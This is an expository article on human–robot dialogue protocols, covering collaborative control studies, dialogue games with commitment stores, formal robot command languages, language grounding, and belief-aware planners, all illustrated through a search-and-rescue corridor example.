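# A shared language for humans and robots: exchanging goals, beliefs and confidence, and deciding who decides

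## From giving commands to two-way dialogue

Human–robot dialogue is the exchange of messages by which a person and a robot coordinate their work on a task. People have worked with robots since the 1940s, but at first communication was almost entirely one-way, with a person using switches and levers to control a manipulator arm or a remote vehicle, as Fong, Thorpe and Baur recount in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (2003). Once robots could plan a route or avoid an obstacle by themselves, researchers began to design systems in which the robot can also report what its sensors register, say what it will do next, ask a question or raise an objection.

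Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for survivors while its operator sits outside with the floor plan. The plan shows corridor A as the direct way to the rear rooms, so the operator sends the robot down it. Partway along, the robot's range sensor detects a surface spanning the corridor, and its software marks the corridor as impassable. The operator checks the plan and a dim camera image and thinks the surface is a plastic sheet that the robot could push aside. Either the robot or the operator may be right, because the plan is older than the damage and the sensor cannot tell plastic from plaster.

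Commands do badly here because a command specifies an action but not the reasons for it. A robot told to "go through corridor A" cannot tell whether the operator has seen the obstruction and discounted it or has not seen it. If the robot halts, the operator cannot tell whether the ceiling has collapsed or the battery is flat, and repeating the order does not supply the missing information. In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe a driving robot in nearly this position, whose range sensors contradict each other. They say that without help it can wait for the path to clear, possibly for ever; go round, which takes time and power; or drive on and risk damage. A person who looked at the camera image might settle the matter in a second, but a robot that only takes orders has no way to ask.

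The example resembles situations that researchers have studied. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, illustrate their account of teamwork with imagined search-and-rescue teams of one human and one robot. In one episode the robot, working from a floor plan, finds a heavy object blocking the entrance to a hallway and moves it, because it has a model of what its partner can and cannot lift. Marge and colleagues (2018) collected real dialogue in a collaborative search and navigation task and used it to train an automated system. They collected it with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the robot's software.

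### The terms, applied to corridor A

The search is a *joint task*, meaning that its outcome depends on what both the human and the robot do. The operator cannot enter the building, and the robot does not have the plan.

A *percept* is what an agent's senses or sensors report at a given moment, before any interpretation. The robot's percept is a row of range readings, all about two metres, while the operator's is a grey patch on a screen. A *belief* is what an agent takes to be true of the world, with more or less confidence. The robot believes that something solid fills corridor A, while the operator believes the corridor is passable. Distinguishing percepts from beliefs helps the two parties choose how to resolve a disagreement. Sending a picture may be enough if their percepts differ, but if they have looked at the same picture and still believe different things, they need to exchange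 reasons.

A *goal* is a state of the world that an agent is trying to bring about. Here the operator and the robot have the same goal, which is to have every survivor out of the building. A *plan* is an ordered set of actions meant to reach a goal, and agents with the same goal can still have different plans. The operator plans to go through corridor A and then search the rear rooms, while the robot plans to back out and go round by corridor B.

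*Common ground* is what both parties believe and know that the other believes too. The existence of corridor A is common ground from the start. The obstruction becomes common ground only when the robot has reported it and the operator has acknowledged the report. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that common ground should not include everything, because human attention is limited, and that teammates who work on different parts of a task should share only what is necessary.

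Under *supervisory control*, the human sets the tasks and the robot carries them out. For example, the operator orders a search of the rear rooms and then mostly watches. Under *mixed initiative*, either party may start an exchange or propose an action, so the robot can stop and suggest corridor B without being asked. Fong, Thorpe and Baur write in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* that one participant has the initiative at any stage of a conversation, and that dialogues in which either can take it at any point are by far the hardest to model.

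### Where the proposal came from

The idea that a robot should ask its operator questions came from remote driving. Terrence Fong, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, had built a driving system around a six-wheeled robot about 30 centimetres long. He listed the system's problems in the slides for his 1998 thesis proposal, *Collaborative Control*. The robot's sensors had a short range and could not detect tilt. Operators steered imprecisely, missed obstacles, tipped the vehicle over and lost track of their surroundings. Fong attributed such problems to the assumption that the human is the controller. Under that assumption, the robot's performance depends on one person's skill and attention and on the quality of the radio link, and the robot can sit idle until the next order comes.

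His alternative was to treat the human as a collaborator. The first paper on it, *Collaborative Control* (1999), by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes the human as an imprecise and limited source of information, planning and capability, like any other noisy module of the system. The robot makes requests of the human as a peer. Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis, also called *Collaborative Control*, says dialogue should be used to exchange information, ask questions and resolve differences. The system he and his colleagues built used dialogue a good deal to ask questions. How much it used dialogue to resolve differences is discussed later.

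### What the robot asked, and how it chose

The robots were small wheeled Pioneer-type vehicles with sonar and a camera. The operator used a palm-sized computer to view images and maps and give driving commands. Human and robot exchanged about thirty kinds of message, all fixed in advance and none in free natural language. (Dialogue protocols cover the rules such a set of messages needs.) Some of the robot's messages were statements, for instance that it seemed stuck because its wheels were spinning. Its questions called for a yes-or-no answer or a number. Fong and colleagues list the ten questions paraphrased below, each with the accuracy and expertise it required of the person answering, on a scale from 0 to 100.

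| What the robot asked | Reply | Accuracy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it can drive through what the image shows | yes/no | 50 | 50 |
| Whether the object in the image is a rock (if so, it stays there) | yes/no | 0 | 50 |
| How fast it may drive in a cluttered area, with a map | number | 0–100 | 50 |
| Motors stalled: whether the operator can come and help | yes/no | 0 | 0 |
| Motion control off: whether to switch it on | yes/no | 50 | 0 |
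| Safeguards off: whether to switch them on | yes/no | 50 | 0 |
| Halted before a collision: whether to disable safeguards | yes/no | 100 | 0 |
| Halted by heat: what the new safety level should be | number | 0–100 | 0 |
| Halted by low power: what the new safety level should be | number | 0–100 | 0 |
| Halted before rolling over: whether the operator can come and help | yes/no | 0 | 0 |

Several parts of the robot's software could have questions at once, so a module called the QueryManager chose among them. Each question was stored with its priority, its expiry time and the two requirements in the table. When the operator signalled that he was free, the module discarded expired questions, filtered the rest by the kind of user and delivered the most urgent. The designers set scores by hand for three kinds of user, and these scores never changed during use. A novice had 30 for accuracy and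 30 for expertise, a scientist had 50 and 100, and an expert had 100 and 100. If the filter simply compares these scores with the table, a novice never receives the question about driving through, and only an expert receives the one about disabling the safeguards. A third score represented how often the user could take a question.

The robot also needed a way to proceed when the operator didn't answer. Fong and colleagues required it to be able to keep itself safe, since the operator might be unavailable or wrong. According to *Robot as Partner*, a failure to answer could raise the robot's level of autonomy, so that it continued with less human involvement. But when a safeguard had stopped the robot, it could also stand still until someone replied. In the 1998 slides, the robot announces that it will start wandering at random in ten seconds unless the operator objects. In a surveillance test,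 the robot detected motion and asked whether it had found an intruder. Fong and colleagues remark that, without an answer, it might sensibly begin to follow the person until told to stop, but they did not try this. These defaults matter because they determine what the robot does when the operator has decided nothing. In corridor A, one of them sends the robot off to find its own way and another leaves it parked in front of the obstruction.

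Before the user study, the experimenters ran several demonstrations. In an office, they put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, so the robot stopped and sent the operator a picture. The operator answered yes, and the robot drove on. In another trial, a module picked out possible rocks by colour alone and asked the human about each one. In two others, one operator ran two robots at once, and the system put the more urgent question first, whichever robot it came from. Fong and colleagues report that the robot performed better in the scenarios they examined, but they give no figures and no comparison with a robot that could not ask questions. The trials therefore show that the arrangement works, but not how much it improves performance.

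### The user study

*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a study in a cluttered research laboratory in Lausanne. Eight volunteers, aged 23 to 38, each spent about an hour driving a robot they had not used before. Six had trained in engineering or computer science, and three had some experience of remote driving. The researchers sorted them into novices, who explored the room, and experts, who first had to get the robot through a narrow doorway. They used contextual inquiry, an interview method borrowed from ethnography in which the researcher watches a person work, takes notes and keeps asking the person to explain their actions. To make sure questions came up, the team fed the robot false sensor data, such as a rising temperature, and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall its motors.

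The first finding was that dialogue helped users, especially novices, understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied but said that the questions kept them aware of what the system was doing. This finding is plausible but is the weaker of the two, because it rests on interviews and nobody drove the same robot without the questions. Fong and colleagues concede that their evidence does not show that dialogue is always beneficial, and they propose a controlled comparison with direct driving.

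The second finding was that human help is a scarce resource. A volunteer code-named Picard tried to take the robot through a narrow passage just as the false temperature rose. He received three questions in quick succession, about the temperature, the gap and the speed, complained that they were annoying and stopped answering until the safeguards refused to let the robot move. The robot repeatedly asked others the same question about battery power, because the voltage dipped whenever it turned on the spot and the QueryManager didn't store their earlier replies. One compared the messages to spam. Some questions also expired before anyone noticed the blinking indicator. The crude method of choosing questions caused part of this scarcity, and a better one would have worn people out more slowly.

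Weariness also affected what users answered, which seems the more serious problem. When the robot stopped because of heat and asked for a new safety level, two volunteers set it as high as they could. One of them, Janeway, did this "so I won't be bothered again". Such an answer reflects the operator's patience much more than any judgment about safe temperatures, but the robot could not tell the difference because its estimate of each user's accuracy stayed fixed. Two other users found that the robot asked whether it could drive through whenever space was tight, so they deliberately steered it at narrow openings, waited for the question and said yes. Users who did not discover this could not get the robot through tight passages at all.

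The robot and its user also lacked common ground. One user, Neelix, could not tell from the camera image what the robot proposed to drive through, or where, although the designers had assumed the image would make this obvious. The researchers concluded that the image should mark the obstacle or the intended route. Likewise, in corridor A, the operator may misunderstand "can I drive through?" if they are looking at a doorway to the left and the robot has stopped for the sheet straight ahead.

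Users rarely questioned the robot. They could ask it three questions, about its state, its progress and the system, but only Janeway did so more than once. One user explained that he expected the robot to raise anything important. Fong and colleagues infer that commands from the human and questions from the robot may be enough. That may be true for driving round a laboratory, but it seems doubtful for a damaged building, where the operator may well want to know why the robot thinks the corridor is shut.

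### When the answer does not settle it

Suppose the robot in corridor A, like these robots, sends a picture and asks whether it can drive through. The operator says yes, but the range sensor still reports a surface from wall to wall. The sample messages in *Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2001), by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, let the robot report a problem and its cause, but none lets either side challenge an answer. In the same paper, the robot may modify inappropriate human advice, while the human keeps control of higher-level strategy. That division is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether driving through corridor A is strategy or execution.

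Fong's 1998 slides had already raised the problem of who decides. In an imagined exchange, one party prefers to go to B based on map data, the other would rather go to A first, and the robot, stuck at A, offers an image. The slides call for a mechanism to decide who is "right" and list the component that decides who is "in charge" among the hardest to build. The volunteers ran into the same problem. After the robot reported stalled motors, the one code-named Spock said, "The robot seems to decide how to use me." The researchers replied that the robot took control of the dialogue only when it could not function, but admitted that "unable to function" can be subjective and that some arbitration is needed.

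Sklar, Azhar and colleagues observe that in most human–robot systems the human makes all the high-level decisions and the robot reports its findings. They argue that the way to real collaboration is for the two to engage in logical argument. The robot in corridor A could then present its reasons, and the operator could answer them. Two questions remain. The first is which of their percepts, beliefs, goals, plans and degrees of confidence the two should exchange, given the operator's limited patience. The second is who holds *decision authority*, the recognised right to settle what will be done, when they still disagree after the exchange or have no time for it.

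## The parts of a dialogue protocol, and whether plain language is enough

A *dialogue protocol* is a set of rules for which messages the parties may send, who may send them and when, and how the exchange ends. Fong and colleagues gave their robot a fixed set of messages but few rules on how one message should follow another. The robot could repeat a question that the operator had already answered, and it had no way to challenge the answer.

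A *dialogue game* treats each message as a *move* that is legal in some positions and illegal in others. Some dialogue games have no concept of winning or losing. Computer scientists took the idea from philosophy, where the study of rule-governed argument goes back to Aristotle. According to McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, it attracted them because general-purpose languages for communication between programs leave a program too many options at every turn, so the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. The rules of a dialogue game reduce those options.

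### The six parts, with rules for corridor A

McBurney and Parsons list seven kinds of rule. *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) uses six of them to manage conversations between a person and a robot. It has no separate heading for how commitments combine. The six are easiest to follow alongside a small protocol for corridor A.

*Commencement rules* define when a dialogue may start. In corridor A, either party may open one if it believes the next step of the plan will fail. Without this permission, the robot would have to wait for the operator to notice that something is wrong.

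*Permitted moves*, which McBurney and Parsons call locutions, are the kinds of message a party can send. Five are enough here. A party can assert a claim, challenge the other's claim by asking for a reason, justify its own claim by giving a reason, accept something the other has said, or retract something it said earlier. Each move works with any topic, so a party can challenge a claim about a corridor in the same way as a claim about a battery.

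*Combination rules* determine which moves may or must follow which. In corridor A, when one party challenges a claim, the other must immediately give a reason or retract the claim. This rule is a softer version of one in Fatio, a protocol by McBurney and Parsons, which requires a reason. Neither party in corridor A may also assert something while still committed to its opposite.

*Commitment rules* determine how each move changes the speaker's *commitment store*, the public record of what that party has asserted or accepted. Asserting or accepting a claim adds it to the store, justifying a claim adds the reason, and retracting an item removes it. A challenge adds nothing, though Fatio requires the challenger to be ready to defend its doubt. McBurney and Parsons's seventh kind of rule, on combining commitments, also belongs here. When a new claim contradicts an old one, the rules can either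 let it replace the old claim or forbid it until the speaker withdraws the old claim. Corridor A uses the second policy.

*Speaker order* determines whose turn it is. The operator and the robot alternate, but a party that has just accepted something may make one more move. An earlier list in McBurney, Parsons and Johnson's *When are two protocols the same?* had no heading for speaker order, and some agent languages let anyone speak at any time.

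*Termination rules* define when the dialogue ends. This dialogue ends when its opening claim is in both stores or in neither, and after twelve moves at the latest.

### Eight moves

The table follows one dialogue under these rules. Both stores start empty.

| Move | Robot's store | Operator's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot asserts that corridor A is blocked | blocked | – |
| 2. The operator challenges this | blocked | – |
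| 3. The robot gives its reason: a surface spans the corridor from wall to wall | blocked, surface | – |
| 4. The operator accepts that there is a surface | blocked, surface | surface |
| 5. The operator asserts that it is a loose plastic sheet | blocked, surface | surface, sheet |
| 6. The robot challenges this | blocked, surface | surface, sheet |
| 7. The operator gives a reason: it changed shape between two camera images | blocked, surface | surface, sheet, changed shape |
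| 8. The robot retracts its claim that the corridor is blocked | surface | surface, sheet, changed shape |

The dialogue ends at move 8 because neither store now contains "blocked". Move 4 was important because, from then on, both stores contained the surface and both parties could see that they did. The surface was therefore common ground, and only its material was in dispute.

The robot withdrew its objection but never accepted that the surface is a sheet. If it drives on and hits plasterboard, the record will show who claimed that the surface was plastic and on what grounds. The two also have not agreed on a route, because these moves settle only beliefs. To agree on one, they would need what the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe call a deliberation dialogue, in which the parties decide together what to do. They would probably also need another move for proposing a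 plan. McBurney and Parsons note that a proposal can commit the speaker to less than an assertion does.

Written rules also let a designer look for faults before anyone uses the protocol. One method is to treat each move as a change of state and search for states with no legal way out. The corridor protocol has such a fault. If the operator has no reason to offer at move 7 and retracts "sheet", the robot must speak next, but it may have nothing to add and has no move for passing. The twelve-move limit prevents a related fault, in which a party asserts and retracts the same claim forever. Designers have had little other guidance. McBurney and Parsons report that they and Michael Wooldridge once listed thirteen desirable properties for such protocols, checked several protocols against them, and found that all fell short to some degree.

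### Why the record is public and beliefs are private

Beliefs make a poor basis for rules because the other party cannot inspect them. Under FIPA ACL, a widely used standard for agent communication, a program may inform another of something only if the program believes it, intends the hearer to believe it, and thinks the hearer has no opinion on it yet. McBurney and Parsons object that checking these conditions means looking inside the program, and that a clever enough program could fake any internal state. People are no easier to inspect, as the volunteer Janeway's choice of safety level shows.

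Singh argues in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that communication is inherently public and that a message's meaning should rest on social relations between the parties. A commitment store applies this view by attaching consequences to what a party has said, whatever it privately thinks. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, who originated the idea of a commitment store, wrote that a speaker's store "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

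Azhar and Sklar built this separation into their robot, which updates both commitment stores after every utterance but revises its beliefs only when the dialogue has ended. In corridor A, such a robot would record at move 5 that the operator is committed to "sheet". It could reason about that claim and challenge it while still believing that there is a solid wall. Their robot also bases its model of the human's beliefs on the human's commitment store. Azhar and Sklar assume that the human tells the truth and concede that this limits the system outside the laboratory.

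With a public record, each party can demand a reason for any claim in the other's store and can object when a new claim contradicts an old one. If the rules cover promises, each can also demand that the other act on them. McBurney and Parsons, following the philosopher Adolf Reinach, point out that a promise binds only once the hearer has accepted it, and that afterwards only the hearer can release the speaker. By contrast, the person who gives a command can withdraw it. So if the robot promises to return within ten minutes and the operator accepts, the robot can't stay out to explore another room unless the operator releases it from the promise. A store would also have spared Fong's volunteers some irritation if the rules had barred the robot from repeating a question while the earlier answer still stood.

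### A formal language for what the moves contain

The corridor protocol doesn't specify how to write "corridor A is blocked" so that a planner can use it. *A High Level Language for Human Robot Interaction* (Baral, Lumpkin and Scheutz, 2017) proposes a language for this purpose, divided into a Robot Input Language and a Robot Output Language. The input language has separate parts for directives, new knowledge, questions, and answers to the robot's questions. The output language has parts for the robot's reports, answers and questions. Most of the paper is about directives, which it expresses by adding goals and formulas about time to Golog, a logic programming language for describing actions.

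One of their examples is the instruction "Continue all the way to the end of the hallway". It becomes:

`while ¬has(self, at_end, X) ∧ is(X, hall) do go_straight_one_step`

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X stands for whichever object fits the description. The line means "as long as X is a hall and you are not at the end of it, go straight ahead one step". The formula makes explicit that the robot must check its position after each step, which the English sentence only implied. When the robot reaches the end of the hall, it replies "done".

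The language also separates actions from goals. "Turn right" names an action, but "Go out of the room" becomes the goal of being outside the current room at some later time, and the robot has to find a plan to achieve it. For every directive, Baral and colleagues define which sequences of actions and replies count as carrying it out. If the operator tells the robot to turn left or right, two sequences count, so he knows beforehand that he must accept either.

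In a thesis, Lumpkin (2012) argues that an intermediate language between English and robot commands saves engineering work. Developers need to build a translator from English only once, and each type of robot then needs only a translation from the intermediate language into its own commands.

Baral and colleagues' language gives a robot no way to explain a failure, which is a problem in cases like corridor A. In their example, a robot is ordered to go to the end of a hallway and turn right, but debris has made the hallway impassable. The robot replies "failed" without giving a reason, because the only replies they defined were "yes", "no", "done", "failed", requested values and simple acknowledgements. They left explanations of failure to future work. An operator who receives "failed" therefore has no stated reason to challenge. The language also has no commitment stores, so on its own it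 is a way of writing messages and not a full dialogue game.

It handles conflicting orders better. In an imagined rescue, a robot called Cindy is fetching a medical kit for one commander when another tells her to follow him. The robot recognises that the goals conflict and sends a "clarify" message containing both, and the second commander lets her carry on with her errand. Baral and colleagues ran scenes like this in a simulator and also checked the language against a collection of dialogues between people doing a remote search task. The language could express the conversations, and the simulated robot carried out the tasks. But they report no study with human operators, and the states of objects were programmed in beforehand, so the test gives little evidence about whether a robot could fill in these formulas from its own sensors.

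### Do language models make this unnecessary?

Even when a language model turns an operator's ordinary English into robot behaviour, formal languages are unnecessary only if the robot parses free speech reliably, its words are tied to what it senses and does, and both sides keep the same record of what they agreed. Howard, Stump and colleagues (2022), in *An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots*, give good reasons for preferring ordinary language. Structured languages take long training and restrict what people and robots can tell each other, whereas in English an operator can move from the search of a whole building to the debris in front of one door without changing tools.

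Progress in language models helps the premise of *reliable parsing* most. *Trust in Language Grounding*, a survey by Bossens and Evers (2022), reports that large language models already led in turning sentences into representations that a machine can use. Howard and colleagues demonstrated spoken and typed instructions on three ground vehicles. They also list where a spoken exchange can go wrong, from speech recognition through parsing to the generation of a reply, and they back up speech with a touchscreen, a glove that registers gestures and a belt that vibrates. One of two roboticists whom Bossens and Evers interviewed advised training a cleaning robot on a limited vocabulary and agreeing the names of rooms and objects with the user in advance. That advice predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it should count for little against a robot built today. It seems reasonable to grant, for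 the rest of the argument, that the robot gets the words right.

*Grounding* is the connection between words and the things, actions and events they refer to. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad described the problem that symbols defined only by other symbols have no connection to the world. Some researchers consider this problem solved, and Bossens and Evers describe systems that take a sentence and find the object it describes in an image. Howard and colleagues give their robots a central model of the surroundings, which records each object's position and properties, and interpret every instruction against it. Bossens and Evers caution, however, that a model trained on text has no direct sensory experience, and that fluent translation does not establish that the system knows what the words refer to. In their view, causes, times and intentions are much harder to ground than objects.

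"Blocked" is one of the harder words because its meaning depends on the robot's body as much as on what the camera sees. A vision system may correctly label the surface in corridor A as plastic sheeting without determining whether this robot, with its weight and wheels, can get past. Better models may well learn to judge this. To test whether they had, the robot would have to predict which obstacles it can pass and then try them, because a high score on a language test would not show it.

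Bossens and Evers also asked what would make people trust a robot to understand words as deeply as a person does, which they call trusting its grounding. They put six multiple-choice questions to 149 members of the public about a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light, and illustrated five of the six with videos. The questions covered abilities such as clarifying an unclear order, noticing that a task is impossible, and following a pointing gesture. On a scale from 0 to 4, all six abilities averaged between 3.2 and 3.4. These averages are not very informative, since people tend to say a useful ability matters when asked, and none of the respondents had worked with the robot.

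The free comments are more useful. Thirty respondents wanted the robot to confirm in dialogue that it had understood, for instance by repeating the command or stating its interpretation, and thirteen wanted confirmation by other means, such as a light or a sound. Twenty-one would be satisfied if it just kept doing the job properly. Many of these respondents were in effect asking for something like an "accept" move that also states what is being accepted.

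*A shared record* is the premise that better language models do least to secure. Howard and colleagues' system keeps earlier statements, so it can combine the operator's answer to a clarifying question with the original order. A saved transcript also helps, but it doesn't settle what the words committed anyone to. McBurney and Parsons compare "I command you to wash the car" with "I promise you to wash the car". The sentences have the same form but differ in who must wash the car and who can cancel the obligation.

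"OK" is worse, because it can mean that the listener has heard, agrees or will act. In the Cindy scene, the robot, Cindy, takes on a duty when she says "OK" to an order to stay out of the enemy's sight. The second commander gives up a claim on her when he says "OK" to her explanation about the medical kit. Baral and colleagues translate both as "acknowledged". A formal language can therefore also leave the record unclear if its designers omit distinctions that matter.

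A language model could keep the record itself by reading the conversation and filling in the two stores. That may be the best arrangement, but it still relies on a formal record. If the operator has only the transcript and the model keeps a private summary, the two can come to differ without either party noticing. The argument for plain language is therefore a good reason not to make operators learn formulas, but it doesn't justify giving up a small set of explicit commitments that both sides can read and correct. On the evidence here, a robot that talks freely needs such a set at least as much as a robot with thirty fixed messages.

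### How people talk when they may say anything

The case for plain language also depends on people telling the robot what it needs when they speak freely. Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*, using pictures of a robot called HERB behind a table of coloured cups. Participants wrote instructions for getting all the cups onto a tray. HERB moves one cup at a time with one arm, and its planning software can take a long time to find an order in which no cup blocks the next.

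In a pilot with nine people, most began by stating only the goal, such as "place all cups in the tray". One person dictated every step at first, then got bored and became vague. A goal alone is easy to parse but useless to the planner, which already has it. The participants did have useful knowledge, but had seen no reason to mention it. When the researchers asked them to spell out what order to work in, their answers shortened the planning time, even before anyone had explained how the robot plans.

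Scalise and colleagues then told people that the robot has to try out many arm movements and that crowded cups make this harder, but did not tell them how to phrase instructions. People switched to long lists that named each cup in turn. The researchers explain the change with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People state just the goal when they assume the robot is capable, but write something close to a program once they have heard about its limits.

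The first of two online experiments, with fifty participants, confirmed the pattern on tables of three to seven objects. The researchers measured how programmer-like the language was by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as people repeat themselves. The ratio dropped sharply after the researchers explained the robot's abilities, and nearly everyone now gave complete orderings. When participants then learned that the robot also understood partial instructions, which deal with groups of objects and leave the order within a group open, many began using them. Partial instructions still saved the planner considerable time, and people rated them less mentally demanding than complete lists.

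In larger scenes with twenty-four objects, most of the fifty new participants gave general instructions or described a strategy, and continued to do so after learning about the robot's limits. Complete orderings became more common only when the researchers described the kinds of phrasing they wanted, and even then were half as common as in the smaller scenes. Mental demand rose after training and did not come down again, while satisfaction with the instructions fell. The planner was too slow on scenes of this size for a comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the extra effort would have helped.

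Since the explanations came in a fixed order, some of the change may be due to practice or fatigue. The participants also wrote about still pictures, and HERB never answered. Even so, the results suggest that if people say less to a listener they think capable, a robot that speaks fluently through a language model may get less of the information it needs. The first experiment also suggests a remedy, because people changed how they spoke once they knew what would help. Scalise and colleagues told them this in written explanations partway through the study, but leave open how a robot should ask for help during the work.

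## Disclosing goals, plans and beliefs about the world

The five moves of the corridor protocol work with any content, so they don't determine what the operator and the robot should tell each other. They can't report everything, since Fong's volunteers lost patience after a few questions. The information worth sharing depends on where they differ. They can share a goal but differ about the plan, or agree about both and still get in each other's way.

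### Goals, intentions and plans

An *intention* is a commitment to carry out all or part of a particular plan. An agent can know a plan without intending to follow it. The Corridor A case began with one goal and two plans.

Now suppose the surface turned out to be plastic, and both parties know that either corridor will do. The operator intends the robot to take corridor A and has sent a stretcher team down corridor B. The robot intends to take corridor B because it is wider. The operator and robot have the same goal, know the same plans and hold no false belief about the building, so exchanging maps or camera images would not help. Before it meets the stretcher team, the robot needs to announce that it is about to take corridor B.

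Two agents can also follow the same plan with different goals. If the robot's goal is to map the building and the operator's is to find survivors, the plan for both goals may be to send the robot down corridor A. The difference shows only when someone calls out from a side room, because the operator wants the robot to stop and its mapping goal gives it no reason to.

Briggs and Scheutz, in *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions*, separate what a robot knows about its own movements from the goals that drive them. In their example, an operator orders a wheeled transport robot to a place called alpha and orders a small drone to follow it. When the operator asks the drone where it is going, it replies that it is going to alpha with the transport. The drone worked this out from the two orders, but it has no goal of being at alpha. If it did, it might fly there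 alone, and it would carry on to alpha even if the operator sent the transport somewhere else. An operator who takes the drone's reply for a goal will therefore predict the wrong behaviour when the orders change.

### Beliefs about the other's beliefs

The robot has to estimate what the operator already believes before deciding whether to mention the obstruction. If he knows about it and has sent the robot to push it aside, a report wastes his attention. If he doesn't know and the robot silently turns round, he will probably think it has broken down. The robot's estimate is a *nested belief*, a belief about someone's belief. For example, the robot may believe that the operator believes the corridor is passable.

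Nested beliefs also affect how a speaker should phrase a message. In another of Briggs and Scheutz's examples, the operator asks the transport whether it is at a certain point, and the transport says yes. The drone is at that point and can't see the transport, so it says, "I do not see Transport 1." This corrects the operator only if he believes that the drone is at that point. Otherwise he will conclude that the drone is looking in the wrong place, so the drone must also give its position.

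In theory, full mutual belief requires an endless series of levels. Each party must believe the claim, believe that the other believes it, believe that the other believes that they believe it, and so on. Clodic, Ransan and colleagues stop at four levels in *A management of mutual belief for human-robot interaction*. The robot holds all four levels itself, because it can only estimate what a person believes from what the person says and does. The table applies their scheme to a report about corridor A.

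| Event | What the robot now believes |
|---|---|
| The range sensor detects a surface | The corridor is blocked |
| The operator acknowledges the robot's report | The operator believes that the robot believes this |
| The operator seems to nod | The operator believes it too |
| The operator says "yes, it's blocked" | The operator believes that the robot believes that he believes it |

The acknowledgement in the second row shows only that the report arrived. The operator may still disagree, so the scheme lets the robot record a different value for his belief than for its own. In the third row, the robot can guess what the operator thinks but can't be sure that he meant to tell it anything. Clodic and colleagues have the robot check such unclear signals, for instance by asking "It's OK?" after an apparent nod.

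They treat actions as messages too. In one demonstration, their robot Jido offers a bottle to a man called Thierry. If he walks away, the robot takes this as a clear sign that he has given up the task, but if he stays and doesn't take the bottle, the sign is unclear. Before Jido extends its arm, it must establish that it and the person perceive each other, because someone who hasn't noticed the arm may step into it.

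Visitors often found the first movements of Clodic and colleagues' museum guide robot, Rackham, incoherent because they didn't know how it computed its path. They and the robot had already agreed on the destination, but they couldn't see its plan for getting there. To address this, the team drew the planned path on a map of the museum. Clodic and colleagues report this as an observation from an earlier trial and give no measurements, though the explanation is easy to believe.

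### Choosing between acting, waiting, announcing and asking

A robot that tracks nested beliefs still has to decide what to do when beliefs differ. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) presents EPike, a planner that makes this choice. In the paper's running example, a robot and a human prepare a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the human makes coffee or takes orange juice from the fridge. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass. The robot knows this, but the human may think any container will do.

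The planner describes the task as a set of decisions, here the container and the drink. A complete set of choices is a *subplan*. There are four subplans, and the constraint allows two of them. In this system, an intent is any restriction on the choices, usually a single choice such as "coffee". Actions also restrict the choices. Once the robot has picked up the mug, only coffee is still feasible.

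Zhang and Williams represent agents' beliefs with *conditional doxastic logic*, a formal logic in which agents can be wrong and can change their minds. The logic ranks *possible worlds*, or ways things might be, by how plausible each agent finds them. An agent believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds the agent finds most plausible. A world is usually a list of facts, but Zhang and Williams make each world a list of constraints on the task, so the agents' beliefs are about which plans will work.

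The drink example needs two worlds. In world 1 the constraint holds, and in world 2 it doesn't. The robot considers only world 1 possible, while the human finds world 2 more plausible. The mismatch then takes two lines:

`B_R ¬sat(mug ∧ juice)`

`B_R B_H sat(mug ∧ juice)`

`B_R` means "the robot believes", `B_H` means "the human believes", and `sat` means that a choice is compatible with the constraints. The robot believes that juice in a mug won't work and that the human believes it will.

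The logic is called "conditional" because it also specifies what an agent would believe after learning something new. The agent would believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that the new information doesn't rule out. When the robot explains the constraint, the human rules out world 2, where the robot doesn't believe the constraint, and is left with world 1. This works only if the human already considered world 1 possible. Zhang and Williams can also represent a human who doesn't trust the robot and keeps the old belief after hearing the explanation.

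Each time someone acts or speaks, the planner simulates what could follow over the next three physical actions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It predicts the human's moves from its estimate of the human's beliefs, but scores the results using the robot's own beliefs. If the robot is unsure which situation it is in, the planner assumes the worst one. A course of action scores 1 if it is certain to succeed and 0 if it is certain to fail.

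The planner penalizes talking by multiplying the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for announcing an intent. In the drink example, suppose the human is free to choose first. The robot can wait, see which drink the human takes and fetch the matching container, which scores 1. Explaining the constraint scores 0.9 and announcing "coffee" scores 0.85, so the robot keeps quiet and adapts. If the robot has to fetch the container first, waiting doesn't help, and silently picking up the mug risks the human reaching for the juice, so the robot's best option is to explain. If the human has already decided on a drink and the robot doesn't know which, it can either wait and see or ask.

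The planner also gives a score of 0 to any action that would surprise the human by contradicting their current beliefs, so the robot must explain before it acts. In corridor A, a robot running this planner would explain before turning round if it thought the operator considered the corridor passable.

In the planner, an explanation may fail to convince the human, but an announced intent constrains both parties at once, and the human cannot reject it. When the robot announces "coffee", it has chosen the human's drink. Zhang and Williams say that this reflects a partnership of equals in which no decision belongs to either agent. That assumption is convenient for making drinks, but in a damaged building the operator would surely want the robot's announcement to be a proposal he could turn down.

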